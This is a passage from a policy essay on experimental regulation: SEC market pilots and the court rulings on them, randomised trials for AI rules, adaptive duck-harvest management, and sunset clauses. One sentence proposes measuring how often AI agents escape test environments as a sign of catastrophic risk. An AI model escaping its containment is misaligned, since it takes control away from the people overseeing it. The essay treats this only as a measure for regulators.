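Subtracting the change in untreated shares works only if the rule doesn't affect those shares. In a medical trial, treating one patient usually doesn't affect the others, but traders can move from one share to another. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, used detailed records of orders on the New York Stock Exchange to measure how aggressively short sellers traded, meaning how willing they were to sell at once at the price on offer.

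When the trial began in 2005, short sellers became more aggressive in the exempted shares and less aggressive in the others, probably because they switched to the shares that had become easier to sell short. Comparing the two groups therefore overstated the effect. For example, if a measure of aggressiveness rose by 6 in the exempted shares and fell by 2 in the others because of this switching, the comparison would give an effect of 8, although the exempted shares changed by only 6.

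In 2007 the SEC removed the limits from the remaining two thirds of shares. Short sellers became more aggressive both in those shares and in the ones that had been exempt since 2005. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that this was because traders could now easily short whole baskets of shares at once, which had been difficult while most of the basket was still under the limits. If aggressiveness rises by 10 in the newly freed shares and by 4 in the others, comparing the two groups shows an effect of only 6.

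Researchers can measure spillovers best when they have many separate groups and treat a different proportion of each. In a trial of worm treatments in Kenya, for example, untreated people also benefited because their neighbours were less likely to infect them. The American stock market is a single group, so Boehmer and colleagues had to compare the untreated shares before and after each change, and other events at the time could have affected the comparison.

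Regulation SHO was a good test of what the SEC had set out to measure, but later researchers also used it to study many other outcomes. By 2019 there were more than 50 such studies, according to *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If the trial had no effect on 50 independent outcomes and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false discovery. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that many published results from Regulation SHO and another much-used setting were no longer significant after a correction for this problem. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2020) re-examined four studies that had reported indirect effects and found minimal support for those effects.

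### The tick size pilot

American exchanges have quoted most share prices in steps of one cent since 2001. Some people in finance thought this had hurt small companies, because a dealer earns roughly the gap between the buying and selling price, and a gap of one cent gave dealers little reason to promote a small company's shares or pay analysts to study it. In 2012 Congress told the SEC to study the question. From October 2016 to September 2018, the SEC had exchanges quote the shares of about 1,200 small companies in steps of five cents, while those of similar companies stayed at one cent.

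The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019), signed by several dozen senior economists, reports that analysts didn't cover the five-cent shares more and that investors' trading costs rose substantially. The statement doesn't give a total for those costs. As an example, someone who buys 1,000 shares and sells them again loses $10 if the gap between the buying and selling prices is one cent, and $50 if it is five cents.

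A clear negative result is valuable if it prevents a bad rule, and by that standard the trial was a success. Larger price steps had real support, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill calling for the trial. The SEC let the trial expire and in 2024 decided to cut the minimum step for some shares to half a cent.

The economists object that much cheaper evidence already existed. A five-cent step on a $50 share is about the same, in proportion, as a one-cent step on a $10 share, so researchers could have compared shares at those prices. They could also have studied the smaller steps that the exchanges introduced in 1997 and 2001. The result on analysts is also weaker than the result on costs, because few firms would hire an analyst in response to a rule that might end in two years. The trial probably helped prevent a bad permanent rule, but old data could have provided most of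 the same evidence without costing investors money.

### The transaction fee pilot

For its next trial, the SEC chose a question that researchers hadn't answered with old data. Most American exchanges charge a fee to the taker, the trader who accepts a posted offer to buy or sell, and pass most of it on as a rebate to the maker, the trader who posted the offer. Since 2005, the SEC has capped the fee for most stocks at 0.3 cents a share.

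Brokers usually keep the rebates and pay the fees themselves, so a broker may send a customer's order to the exchange that pays the broker best rather than the one most likely to get the customer a good price. Defenders of rebates say they encourage people to post better prices, which benefits everyone. Nasdaq tried lower fees on 14 stocks for four months in 2015, but the trial was too small to settle the question. In 2016 an SEC advisory committee voted 15 to 1 for a proper trial.

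The SEC adopted a randomised trial of exchange fees and rebates in December 2018. It would have put 1,460 randomly chosen stocks in two test groups of 730. In one group, the fee cap would have dropped to 0.1 cents. In the other, the cap would not have changed, but exchanges could not have paid rebates. All other stocks would have stayed under the existing rules. The trial would have ended after one year unless the SEC extended it for a second.

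The New York Stock Exchange and other exchanges, which earned money from the existing system, sued. In June 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the trial before it began.

### "Aimless" regulation

An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The SEC relied on its general power to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the law on stock markets. Judge Harry Edwards wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020) that this power didn't cover an "aimless 'one-off' regulation" that imposed large, unequal costs merely to find out whether there was a problem.

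The SEC had described a "fundamental disagreement" among exchanges, academics and others about fees, but hadn't taken a side. It hadn't identified a fault in the existing rules, couldn't predict the trial's effects, and hadn't committed itself to doing anything with the results. Edwards wrote that agencies adopt rules to correct problems, not to search for them. The law also forbids the SEC to burden competition unnecessarily, and the trial would have restricted exchanges but not the off-exchange venues that compete with them. He added that even if the SEC could demand data from companies, it couldn't change their terms of business just to see how they react.

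This puts an agency in much the same position as the EPA, which under the old chemicals law had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests. The more uncertain an agency is, the more it needs a trial and the harder it is to justify one. The courts blocked a trial of a question that divided experts, while the tick size pilot went ahead even though many economists had predicted its outcome.

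Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed that the trial was unlawful, but thought the case was much closer than the majority did. She wrote in her concurrence that the SEC "assuredly" has the authority to run trials that help it solve identified problems. One comment letter had counted 17 SEC pilots then pending. The majority had treated the tick size pilot as different on the grounds that Congress had ordered it, but Pillard pointed out that Congress had ordered only a study, and that the SEC had set up the trial under its own powers.

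In Pillard's view, the SEC needed to name a suspected problem within its responsibilities, state a hypothesis and how the data could disprove it, and explain what it might do with the results. Stating a testable hypothesis would not have meant prejudging the outcome. When pressed in court, the SEC could point to only three lines in a 104-page document that described the problem. Her conditions are also good scientific practice. The Roundtable's economists likewise want regulators to set out in advance how possible results would affect their decisions, and to publish their analysis plans so that they can't pick the results they like.

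### A permanent rule without a trial

In 2024 the SEC lowered the fee cap to 0.1 cents per share for nearly all stocks priced at $1 or more, the level it had wanted to test on 730 of them. The exchanges sued again, and this time they lost. In *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's reliance on economic theory and the available studies, and noted that the law imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct their own studies.

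An agency can thus be forbidden to run a trial on part of the market, yet be allowed to impose a permanent rule on the whole market without one. The difference has a legal basis, because in 2024 the SEC had taken a position on the problem. It had also cut the minimum price step, which made a lower fee cap necessary, and it had five more years of research to draw on. But the two rulings give a cautious agency an incentive to claim more confidence than it has.

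Between the two cases, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Now they must decide for themselves what the law means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits. This makes it riskier for an agency to base a trial on vague wording. *Loper Bright* probably wouldn't have changed the 2020 result, because the court in that case refused to defer to the SEC even under the old approach.

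*Loper Bright* doesn't require Congress to authorise every trial by name. When the exchanges suggested in 2025 that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization," the D.C. Circuit replied that *Loper Bright* imposes no such requirement. The Supreme Court requires clear authorisation only for "extraordinary" claims of power, under a separate 2022 decision. A well-justified trial under a broad statute may therefore still be lawful, but no court has applied Judge Pillard's conditions to a new trial.

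### Legal authority for AI trials

No federal agency has a broad statute for frontier AI like the one the SEC has for stock markets. The June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary review, and a president can't impose costs on companies under a power that Congress hasn't granted. If Congress wants an agency to experiment with compulsory rules for frontier models, it would be wise to say so in the law. The law could list the duties the agency may vary, allow it to assign companies to different rules at random, limit how long a trial lasts, and require the agency to publish a hypothesis beforehand and the results afterwards.

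The 2020 ruling interprets a federal law, so it doesn't bind state courts interpreting SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But state agencies also have only the powers their legislatures give them. New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules, so it is in a better position to run a randomised trial than California's Office of Emergency Services.

Courts are probably less likely to strike down trials that relax a rule than trials that add one. Regulation SHO lifted a restriction, while the judges in the 2020 case objected to new and costly requirements. Congress could, for example, have agencies grant some of the waivers under the proposed SANDBOX Act at random. The results would apply only to the kind of company that asks for a waiver, and this approach can test only existing rules.

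### Too few developers

Even with the legal authority to run such a trial, a regulator would have too few AI companies for a precise comparison. Suppose six companies develop frontier models and the regulator puts three of them, chosen at random, under a new security rule. Measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the typical error in comparing the two groups is about 0.8, which is 15 times as large as for the roughly 1,500 listed shares in Regulation SHO. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the rule had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three companies under it did better than all three others.

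Spillovers would make the results of an AI trial even harder to interpret. Developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's safety methods, so an untreated company might improve too. Or it might use the time its rivals spend on compliance to get ahead, which would put pressure on those rivals to cut corners elsewhere. Companies would also know which group they were in, so a regulated company that wanted the rule to disappear could comply as slowly and expensively as possible.

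The harms that matter most are too rare to compare between groups in a trial. If 2% of a chatbot's users come to some harm and a rule cuts this to 1.5%, a trial with about 11,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rule cuts a harm from one user in a million to one in two million, the trial would need about 47 million users in each group for the same chance. Even a trial large enough to detect the effect would be indefensible if it left half the companies without a safeguard where a single failure could injure people everywhere, as with stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon.

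### AI rules that could be tried

A regulator can get around the shortage of developers by randomising something more numerous, most obviously users. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and a trial could show whether one notice at the start works as well as a reminder every half hour. Software companies routinely compare versions of a product this way, so the extra cost would be small. Rules for hospitals, schools or employers that use AI would also suit a trial. To limit spillovers, the regulator could randomise by town or region, applying the rule to half the hospitals in some and all of them in others.

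Regulators could also run randomised trials of the rules for testing AI models. An evaluation may involve hundreds of tasks, and a regulator could randomly assign half of them to the developer's own staff and half to outside evaluators with the same tools and budget. If the outside evaluators got the model to complete many more of the dangerous tasks, that would be good evidence for requiring outside evaluation. The trial would need only one cooperative developer, although the result might not hold for others.

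Auditors could choose at random which of a company's published safety claims to check. The Penn Program on Regulation lists a random audit programme at the US Patent and Trademark Office among examples of federal pilots. If auditors checked 100 randomly chosen claims and found ten to be false, they could estimate that about 10% of all the claims are false, give or take six percentage points. Random audits give an unbiased estimate of how well companies follow a rule, which complaints and tips can't do, but they don't show whether the rule works.

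Incident reporting would suit a randomised trial if the law covered near misses, because there would then be enough reports to compare. The agency could ask for a short account of half the incidents and a full analysis of causes for the other half, then have engineers who don't know the companies judge which reports explain what went wrong. It would have to assign each incident to one of the two groups after the company first reports it, or companies might choose what to report according to how much work the report would take.

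A legislature that has already decided on a rule could randomly assign the dates when companies must start complying. Between 2002 and 2005 the NASD, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, introduced public reporting of corporate bond trades in stages, though not at random, under rules the SEC had approved. Researchers found that the reporting lowered customers' trading costs in the early stages, and regulators then extended it to the remaining bonds covered by the system. For AI, a state could require 500 companies that use hiring software to start yearly bias tests, with a randomly chosen half starting a year before the others. Every company would end up with the same duties, so courts and companies would have less reason to call this unfair, and the state would have a year to compare the two groups.

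## Adaptive management of natural resources

In adaptive management, an agency uses each decision to test rival explanations of how an ecosystem works, then bases the next decision on the result. Wildlife agencies can do this repeatedly because they make much the same decision every year, whereas staggering a rule's starting dates gives a state only one comparison.

The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues proposed adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They argued that no study done before a project could predict all of its effects on an ecosystem. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, formulated the idea mathematically in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). In his treatment, this year's catch limit affects both how many fish there will be next year and how much managers will know about them.

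### Passive and active learning

Suppose a fishery takes 30% of its salmon every year and the stock stays level. Some biologists think the river can't support more salmon, while others think the stock would double if more fish survived to spawn. At that catch rate, the data fit both views. A manager who learns passively picks the policy that looks best and watches what happens, which would teach almost nothing here. One who learns actively might cut the catch to 10% for a few years, which looks worse in the short term but would show which view is right. By the value-of-information calculation, the cut makes sense if the expected gain from better catch limits later exceeds the value of the fish given up now.

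Australia tried active learning off its north-west coast in the 1980s, after valuable fish had become scarce in waters where trawlers worked. Scientists led by Keith Sainsbury had several explanations, including that the trawlers caught too many fish and that their nets tore up the sponges and corals the fish lived among. Managers closed some areas to trawling and left others open. The fish recovered where trawling had stopped, and the results favoured the habitat explanation. Managers let fishers use traps in areas closed to trawlers.

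Experiments like this are rare, partly because people such as trawler crews bear the losses immediately and know it, while the benefits come years later. In the best-known adaptive programme, which sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States, managers learn passively, without varying the rules as an experiment.

### Four models of the mallard

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Americans argued about how many mallards, a common duck, hunters should be allowed to shoot. Some believed hunting deaths were additive, meaning that each duck shot in November left one fewer in spring. Others believed they were compensatory, meaning that the remaining ducks may survive better when hunters thin the flock and so make up the loss, since many ducks die in winter anyway. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* describes how researchers developed new methods, applied them to large data sets, repeated the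 work as more data came in, and still got equivocal results.

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began accounting for the disagreement about hunting in its yearly decision, without waiting for it to be resolved. It also included a second disagreement, about how strongly breeding depends on population size. If the dependence is strong, crowded ducks raise few young and a depleted population recovers quickly. If it is weak, recovery is slower. Combining the two views on hunting with the two on breeding gives four models.

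The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021) describes how the agency sets duck hunting rules each year. The agency chooses between a closed season and three packages of rules, called restrictive, moderate and liberal. In the states along the Mississippi, the liberal package allows 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day. Survey crews count ducks and ponds in spring, mostly from the air. Officials can then consult a table, computed in advance, that lists the package with the best long-term result for each combination of duck numbers, pond numbers and confidence in the four models. Each model then predicts the next spring's population, and the next survey shows how accurate the prediction was.

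### One update

The agency's confidence in a model is a number between 0 and 1, called its weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, changes the weights after each survey:

new weight = (old weight × fit) ÷ (sum of old weight × fit over all four models)

fit = e<sup>−(survey − prediction)² / 2σ²</sup>

Here σ is the typical size of a prediction error. In this example, with invented numbers, σ is 1 million ducks and the survey finds 9.0 million.

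| Model | Prediction (millions) | Old weight | Fit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive deaths, weak dependence | 9.0 | 25% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Compensatory deaths, weak dependence | 9.2 | 25% | 0.98 | 30% |
| Additive deaths, strong dependence | 8.0 | 25% | 0.61 | 18% |
| Compensatory deaths, strong dependence | 8.2 | 25% | 0.73 | 22% |

The two models in which breeding depends only weakly on population density now have 60% of the total weight, up from 50%. The two in which hunting deaths add to natural deaths have about 48%, so the weights on the two views of hunting have hardly changed. Predictions differ by a million ducks between the two views of breeding, but by only 200,000 between the two views of hunting, which is small compared with the usual error.

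The weights measure only how well each model predicts relative to the others. If the survey had found 12 million ducks, all four predictions would have been at least 2.8 million too low, yet the formula would have given the models with weak dependence 97% of the weight. In 1999, all four real models also underpredicted the rise in mallards, which the agency took as a hint that they lacked some important factor.

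### What the programme learned

The real weights are for mid-continent mallards, which breed mainly on the northern prairies and around the Great Lakes. Each model started at 25%, so each side of each dispute started at 50%. The middle column gives the weights reported by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006), and the last column gives those from the final update, in 2019.

| | 1995 | 2006 | 2019 |
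|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting deaths are additive | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| Hunting deaths are compensatory | 50% | 42% | 28% |
| Breeding depends weakly on population size | 50% | 91% | More than 99% |
| Breeding depends strongly on population size | 50% | 9% | Less than 1% |

The dispute over breeding was nearly resolved, but the dispute over hunting, which had started the argument, remained open. After 24 surveys, the odds that hunting deaths add to natural deaths had risen from even to about 2.6 to 1, an average increase of only 4% a year. At that rate, it would take roughly another 50 years for the probability to reach 95%.

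One likely reason is that the agency has never varied hunting much. It has offered the liberal package to mid-continent hunters every year since 1997. The models were built to match the same data from before 1995, and their predictions differ most when hunting is far from its usual level. The weather, however, has caused the population to range from about 6 million to 12 million since 1992, which provided a natural experiment on breeding.

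Even the result on breeding is less certain than the 99% figure suggests. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) compared the four models with a simple forecast that next year's population will equal this year's. The simple forecast's typical error was as small as the top-weighted model's, and its bias was less than a sixth as large. The official models kept predicting too few ducks. The agency may have overcorrected in 2002, when it adjusted them because they were predicting too many.

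Koons and colleagues also suspect that the support for additive deaths is partly an artefact. The share of mallards that hunters shoot tends to change with the number of mallards, and none of the four models allows natural survival to depend on crowding. A model could therefore attribute to hunting some deaths that crowding caused. Scott Boomer, a co-author of the paper, works for the Fish and Wildlife Service and is a lead author of its yearly reports, so the criticism comes partly from inside the programme. The simple forecast can't replace the models, because it leaves out hunting and so can't help anyone choose a season.

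In 2022 the agency replaced the four models with one that estimates how far hunting deaths are offset, instead of choosing between all and nothing. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024) estimates that a liberal season kills about 14% of adult males, including birds that hunters hit but don't retrieve. The agency's figures imply that this lowers an adult male's chance of surviving the year from about 76% to 69%. If the deaths were fully additive, it would fall to 66%, and if they were fully offset, it would stay at 76%. Hunting deaths may therefore be partly offset, though somewhat closer to fully additive than to fully offset, which would help to explain why neither camp won.

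Mallards are at their lowest level in more than 30 years. The 2026 survey counted 5.9 million, 11% fewer than the year before, according to a Ducks Unlimited statement carried by HuntingLife (2026). The agency is still expected to recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl season outlook mallards are down habitat is hope*, scientists blame the decline on drought and lost wetlands and reject the claim that hunting rules caused it. Ducks Unlimited is a conservation group with many hunters among its members. The agency's models support the group's view, but they would support it more strongly if the agency had tried a few shorter seasons.

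### The wider record

Few adaptive management programmes have progressed as far as the one for ducks. *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviews 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to a large experiment, and only two of those had a sound statistical design.

*Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), by Martin Westgate and colleagues, searched the scientific literature for adaptive management projects. Of the 1,336 articles found, only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. The 13 varied greatly in whether they used a model of the ecosystem, kept monitoring it or compared different actions. Agencies don't always publish what they do, so the true number is probably higher, but it is hard for others to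 learn from a programme that publishes nothing.

J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman, in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), call what most American agencies practise "a/m-lite", in which the agency promises to monitor and adjust but doesn't say which results would lead to which change. Courts have rejected some of these plans where a law required definite protection. In 2007 a federal judge in California struck down a plan for the delta smelt, a small threatened fish that water pumps were killing. If the fish reached a danger level, a working group would meet and could recommend action, but the plan didn't require anyone to act.

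Holly Doremus's *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011) argues that agencies should use adaptive management selectively. It makes sense if a gap in knowledge hinders a good decision, if managers can expect to close the gap in time, and if they will still be free to change course. Otherwise, agencies pay for monitoring that can't help them, and they can use the promise to learn later to postpone an unpopular choice.

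### Money, fear or interest

Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, attribute the method's poor record partly to the failure to keep monitoring going, managers' extreme aversion to risk, and their belief that admitting uncertainty looks like incompetence. Monitoring is easy to cut from a budget because stopping it does no visible damage. A manager will take the blame for losing a population of rare fish under an experimental policy, but probably not for losing it slowly under the usual one.

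Walters was harsher and accused researchers and officials of protecting their own programmes. An open question can be useful to an agency that would have to change its policy if someone answered it, and to a scientist whose funding depends on its staying open. Johnson and Pine make a milder version of this argument in *Governing for Learning*. They think the failures follow predictably from what institutions reward, without bad faith. Agencies promote people for caution and consistency, so over time they fill senior posts with people poorly suited to running experiments. Near the Grand Canyon, where smallmouth bass threaten native fish, they warn that institutions may look for one authoritative forecast of the invasion when they would do better to write down several and monitor to see which comes true.

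The duck programme is a useful test of these explanations because it was well funded. Its surveys are among the largest of any wildlife in the world, yet the agency kept the same four basic models for 27 years. Koons and colleagues point out that it also had yearly data on survival, from leg bands that hunters return, and on breeding, from the wings of ducks they shoot. Until 2022 it didn't use those data to update the weights on its models. It also never risked a restrictive season to settle the question about hunting. Money is evidently necessary, since the programme learned nothing about the weights in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic grounded the survey. But lack of money can't explain why the agency was slow to revise its models and unwilling to experiment. Hunters' objections and institutional habit are better explanations.

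The caution was perhaps reasonable. Hunters would have lost a good deal from shorter seasons, and if liberal seasons were the best choice under all four models in most years, knowing which model was right would rarely have changed the decision.

### The same conditions in frontier AI

The duck programme worked as well as it did because it had an agreed goal, rival models that scientists had written down beforehand, a yearly measurement, and a decision tied to the result. Frontier AI regulation has parts of some of these features.

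**An agreed goal.** The agency aims for the largest total harvest over the long run, which also requires it to keep the population healthy. Johnson, who helped design the programme, and Pine write that managers later came to see this goal as a poor proxy for what hunters wanted, which was to take part in hunting and enjoy it. But the goal was precise enough to rank the packages. On the Missouri River, people who wanted the water for different purposes shared no such goal, and some worked outside the official process to limit what that process could do for endangered species. AI policy looks more like the Missouri case. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but doesn't specify how much of it is acceptable, or how long a delay would be justified to reduce it. The EU's Code of Practice has each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

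Each model of the duck population had to make a numerical prediction that the survey could contradict. No frontier AI law requires anyone to submit competing predictions. Developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which state what a company will do if a model reaches them, but not whether or when the company expects that to happen. People who think the danger is large and people who think it is small can therefore both cite the same year's events as support.

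Government crews, rather than hunters who want longer seasons, have surveyed ducks every year since 1955. AI developers mostly run their own tests, which go out of date as models improve, and the states' yearly incident totals can rise even as AI gets safer. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so a regulator would have to measure an earlier sign of danger, such as how often AI agents get out of test environments, and then show that it is related to the risk of catastrophe.

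American law helps adaptive management by forcing the government to make a decision even when the evidence is poor. Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, nobody may hunt ducks unless the federal government opens a season. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for authorizing seasonal migratory game bird hunting* (2026) loosens the procedure by replacing the yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years, which the agency will update sooner if its decision frameworks call for a change. Officials will still decide on harvest levels each year.

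For AI the default is the opposite. A developer may release a model unless someone finds a reason and a legal power to stop it, so a regulator that learns nothing does not have to act. California's yearly review of SB 53 is only advisory. AI companies' if-then commitments are closer to the duck table, but each company writes its own commitments and can change them.

Johnson and Pine recommend adaptive management only for decisions that recur, where managers have a fair degree of control and know roughly what they don't know. These conditions are harder to meet through better drafting. For "deep" uncertainty, where people can't even list the possibilities, they advise other methods. Much of the argument about loss of control over AI involves deep uncertainty. Unlike catastrophes, mistakes in regulating duck hunting are also mostly reversible, since the agency can shorten the next season.

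The method would suit narrower questions about AI much better, such as how far developers' safety tests understate what their models can do. Suppose one camp predicts that outside testers will raise a model's score on dangerous tasks by 5 percentage points within six months of release, and another predicts 25. If six developers each release two major models a year, a regulator would get 12 results a year, half as many as the duck programme got in 24 years. Even if single results had a standard deviation of 20 points, a year of independent results would typically favour the correct camp by about 400 to 1. The regulator could announce beforehand that it will require a wider safety margin as the weight on the 25-point prediction grows. It should also include, as a baseline, the forecast that next year's gap will equal this year's. If neither camp predicts more accurately than this baseline,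 both need a better model.

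## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to make a regular decision, as the law on duck hunting does, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it by a set date. The clause doesn't produce data, so if nobody has collected incident reports or run a trial before that date, lawmakers will know little more than when they first voted.

### Four ways to reopen a law

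Some laws expire automatically, while others expire or continue depending on a vote (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze 2022, for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy). Many Covid-19 laws had sunset clauses, mainly to stop restrictions from outlasting the pandemic. Legislatures also use weaker tools, such as review clauses (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues 2005, *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*). These designs differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

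| Design | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The law ends on the date | The US ban on some assault weapons, which ended in 2004 |
| Required review without expiry | The law continues | US air-quality standards |
| Expiry tied to an event | The law continues until the event, then ends | Medicare waivers that lasted until the Covid-19 emergency ended |
| Delegated power to update | The law continues with its old definitions | The European Commission's power over the AI Act's computing threshold |

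### Why a temporary law might be better informed

In 1787 Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would force Congress to debate regularly whether the country still needed an army. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) develops this into a general argument for temporary laws on newly recognised risks. Lawmakers have at least as much information at the second vote as at the first, and any panic that followed a disaster has had time to fade. Companies that will need lawmakers' votes again also have a reason not to mislead them.

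Critics object that temporary laws leave people unsure of their legal position. Ranchordás (2015) replies in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that keeping up makes them more dependable in the long run.

A legislature can repeal a permanent law at any time, so an expiry date matters most when passing laws is hard. In the earlier example, a strict rule costs 10, and a lax one costs 200 if the risk is high and nothing if it is low. Suppose that by the expiry date lawmakers have learned whether the risk is high, but they fail to act half the time. If the strict rule is permanent, their failure does damage when the risk is low, because an unnecessary rule stays in place. If the rule expires, their failure does damage when the risk is high, because society bears a cost of 200 instead of 10.

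With a 10% chance of high risk, the expected loss from inaction is 4.5 under the permanent rule and 9.5 under the temporary one. Expiry is the better default only if that chance is below 5%, the same threshold as in the original choice. People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely therefore have good reason to prefer a review clause to a sunset clause. But Gersen thinks temporary laws are usually easier to pass, and these people are better off with a strict rule that might lapse than with no rule.

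### What goes wrong at renewal

Renewal can become routine. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on whom employers hired. But it let a tax break for employers' legal services plans expire in 1992, and Gersen finds no general pattern of automatic renewal or expiry. Kysar (2011) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

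Many American states put expiry dates on agencies or regulations. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study of these laws that found the most consistent gains where the dates applied to agencies, though the results varied between states. The dates worked best when lawmakers might let something lapse and had to actively choose to keep it, and otherwise became symbolic. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. The Mercatus Center, which also favours lighter regulation, describes state sunset reviews as mainly a way for legislatures to gain influence over agencies, so even an active review may have little to do with evidence.

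Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. They may spend less on each round when a law lasts only a few years, because they have less to gain, but companies can afford repeated lobbying more easily than most of their critics can. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, speculate that this is why public-interest groups rarely campaign for regular reviews. Companies, too, may prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing.

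An expiry date can also distort the evidence that lawmakers are waiting for. Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million on a monitoring system that would save it $3 million a year in the cost of complying with a reporting law. The system pays for itself if the law lasts five years, but not if it ends after three. A developer that expects the law to end after three years will do the work by hand, and the law will look more expensive to lawmakers than a permanent one would be. In this example, though, a one-in-six chance of a two-year renewal would be enough to justify buying the system.

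Gersen warns that temporary tax breaks have the opposite problem, because people rush to use them before they expire, which makes them look more effective than they are. He therefore expects lawmakers to learn more from temporary laws when the evidence comes from outside, such as from scientific research, than when it depends on how companies respond to the law.

Most temporary laws also apply to everyone at once, so they lack the comparison group that allowed the tick size pilot to produce a clear result by the time it expired. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design limits what many experimental laws can show about cause and effect.

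### Drug user fees

In the years before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA often took two years or more to review a new drug. The act let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. The fees expire after five years unless Congress renews them, which it has done six times, most recently in 2022. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry, consults patients and the public, and sends Congress its recommendations. It also reports every year on how many deadlines it met.

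Congress has used the renewals to change the law in response to evidence. At first the FDA could spend the fees only on work before approval. In 2002 Congress let it spend some of them on the safety of recently approved drugs. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and in 2006 the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, made 25 proposals for better monitoring. The 2007 renewal act gave the FDA power to order safety studies and new warnings after approval.

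Evidence about the deadlines themselves had less effect. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data, and Congress kept the deadlines. In 2012 Congress accepted a plan that gave reviewers about two more months for the most novel drugs, but mainly so that fewer applications would need a second round of review.

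Congress can hardly let the fees expire, because they pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews and the agency would have to lay off staff without them. The expiry date is therefore more useful as a deadline for bargaining than as a threat to end the programme. A deadline can also lead Congress to leave out changes that evidence supports. In 2022 the House included the reforms to accelerated approval in its renewal bill, but Congress ran short of time and renewed the fees without them on the last day. It passed the reforms three months later in a separate law.

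### Air-quality standards

McCray and colleagues looked for American regulatory programmes that both produce new knowledge and use it to revise their rules. Of 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five did both. Six others had promised regular reviews, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had taken place. The federal highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any case where a study had led to a change.

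The most developed of the five programmes covers six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. McCray and colleagues found that all five programmes separate assessing evidence from changing rules. This separation makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to fit a decision they have already made.

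The EPA has repeatedly missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. It finished reviews of fine particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be enough anyway, because the science advances slowly.

Evidence changed what the rule measured, which is a deeper change than raising or lowering a limit. The original standard covered all airborne particles, including visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more closely to smaller particles, the EPA switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. A review date can encourage research because scientists and their funders have little reason to study a question that the government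 treats as closed.

The same evidence can still lead to different decisions. In December 2020 the EPA kept its annual limit for the smallest particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Under a new president, it reconsidered the limit and cut it to 9 in February 2024. In November 2025, after another change of government, it asked a federal court to strike down the new limit.

### Terrorism insurance

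After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged several times as much for it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the government to sharing insurers' losses from a large attack. Congress wanted to give the market time to recover, so it limited the programme to three years.

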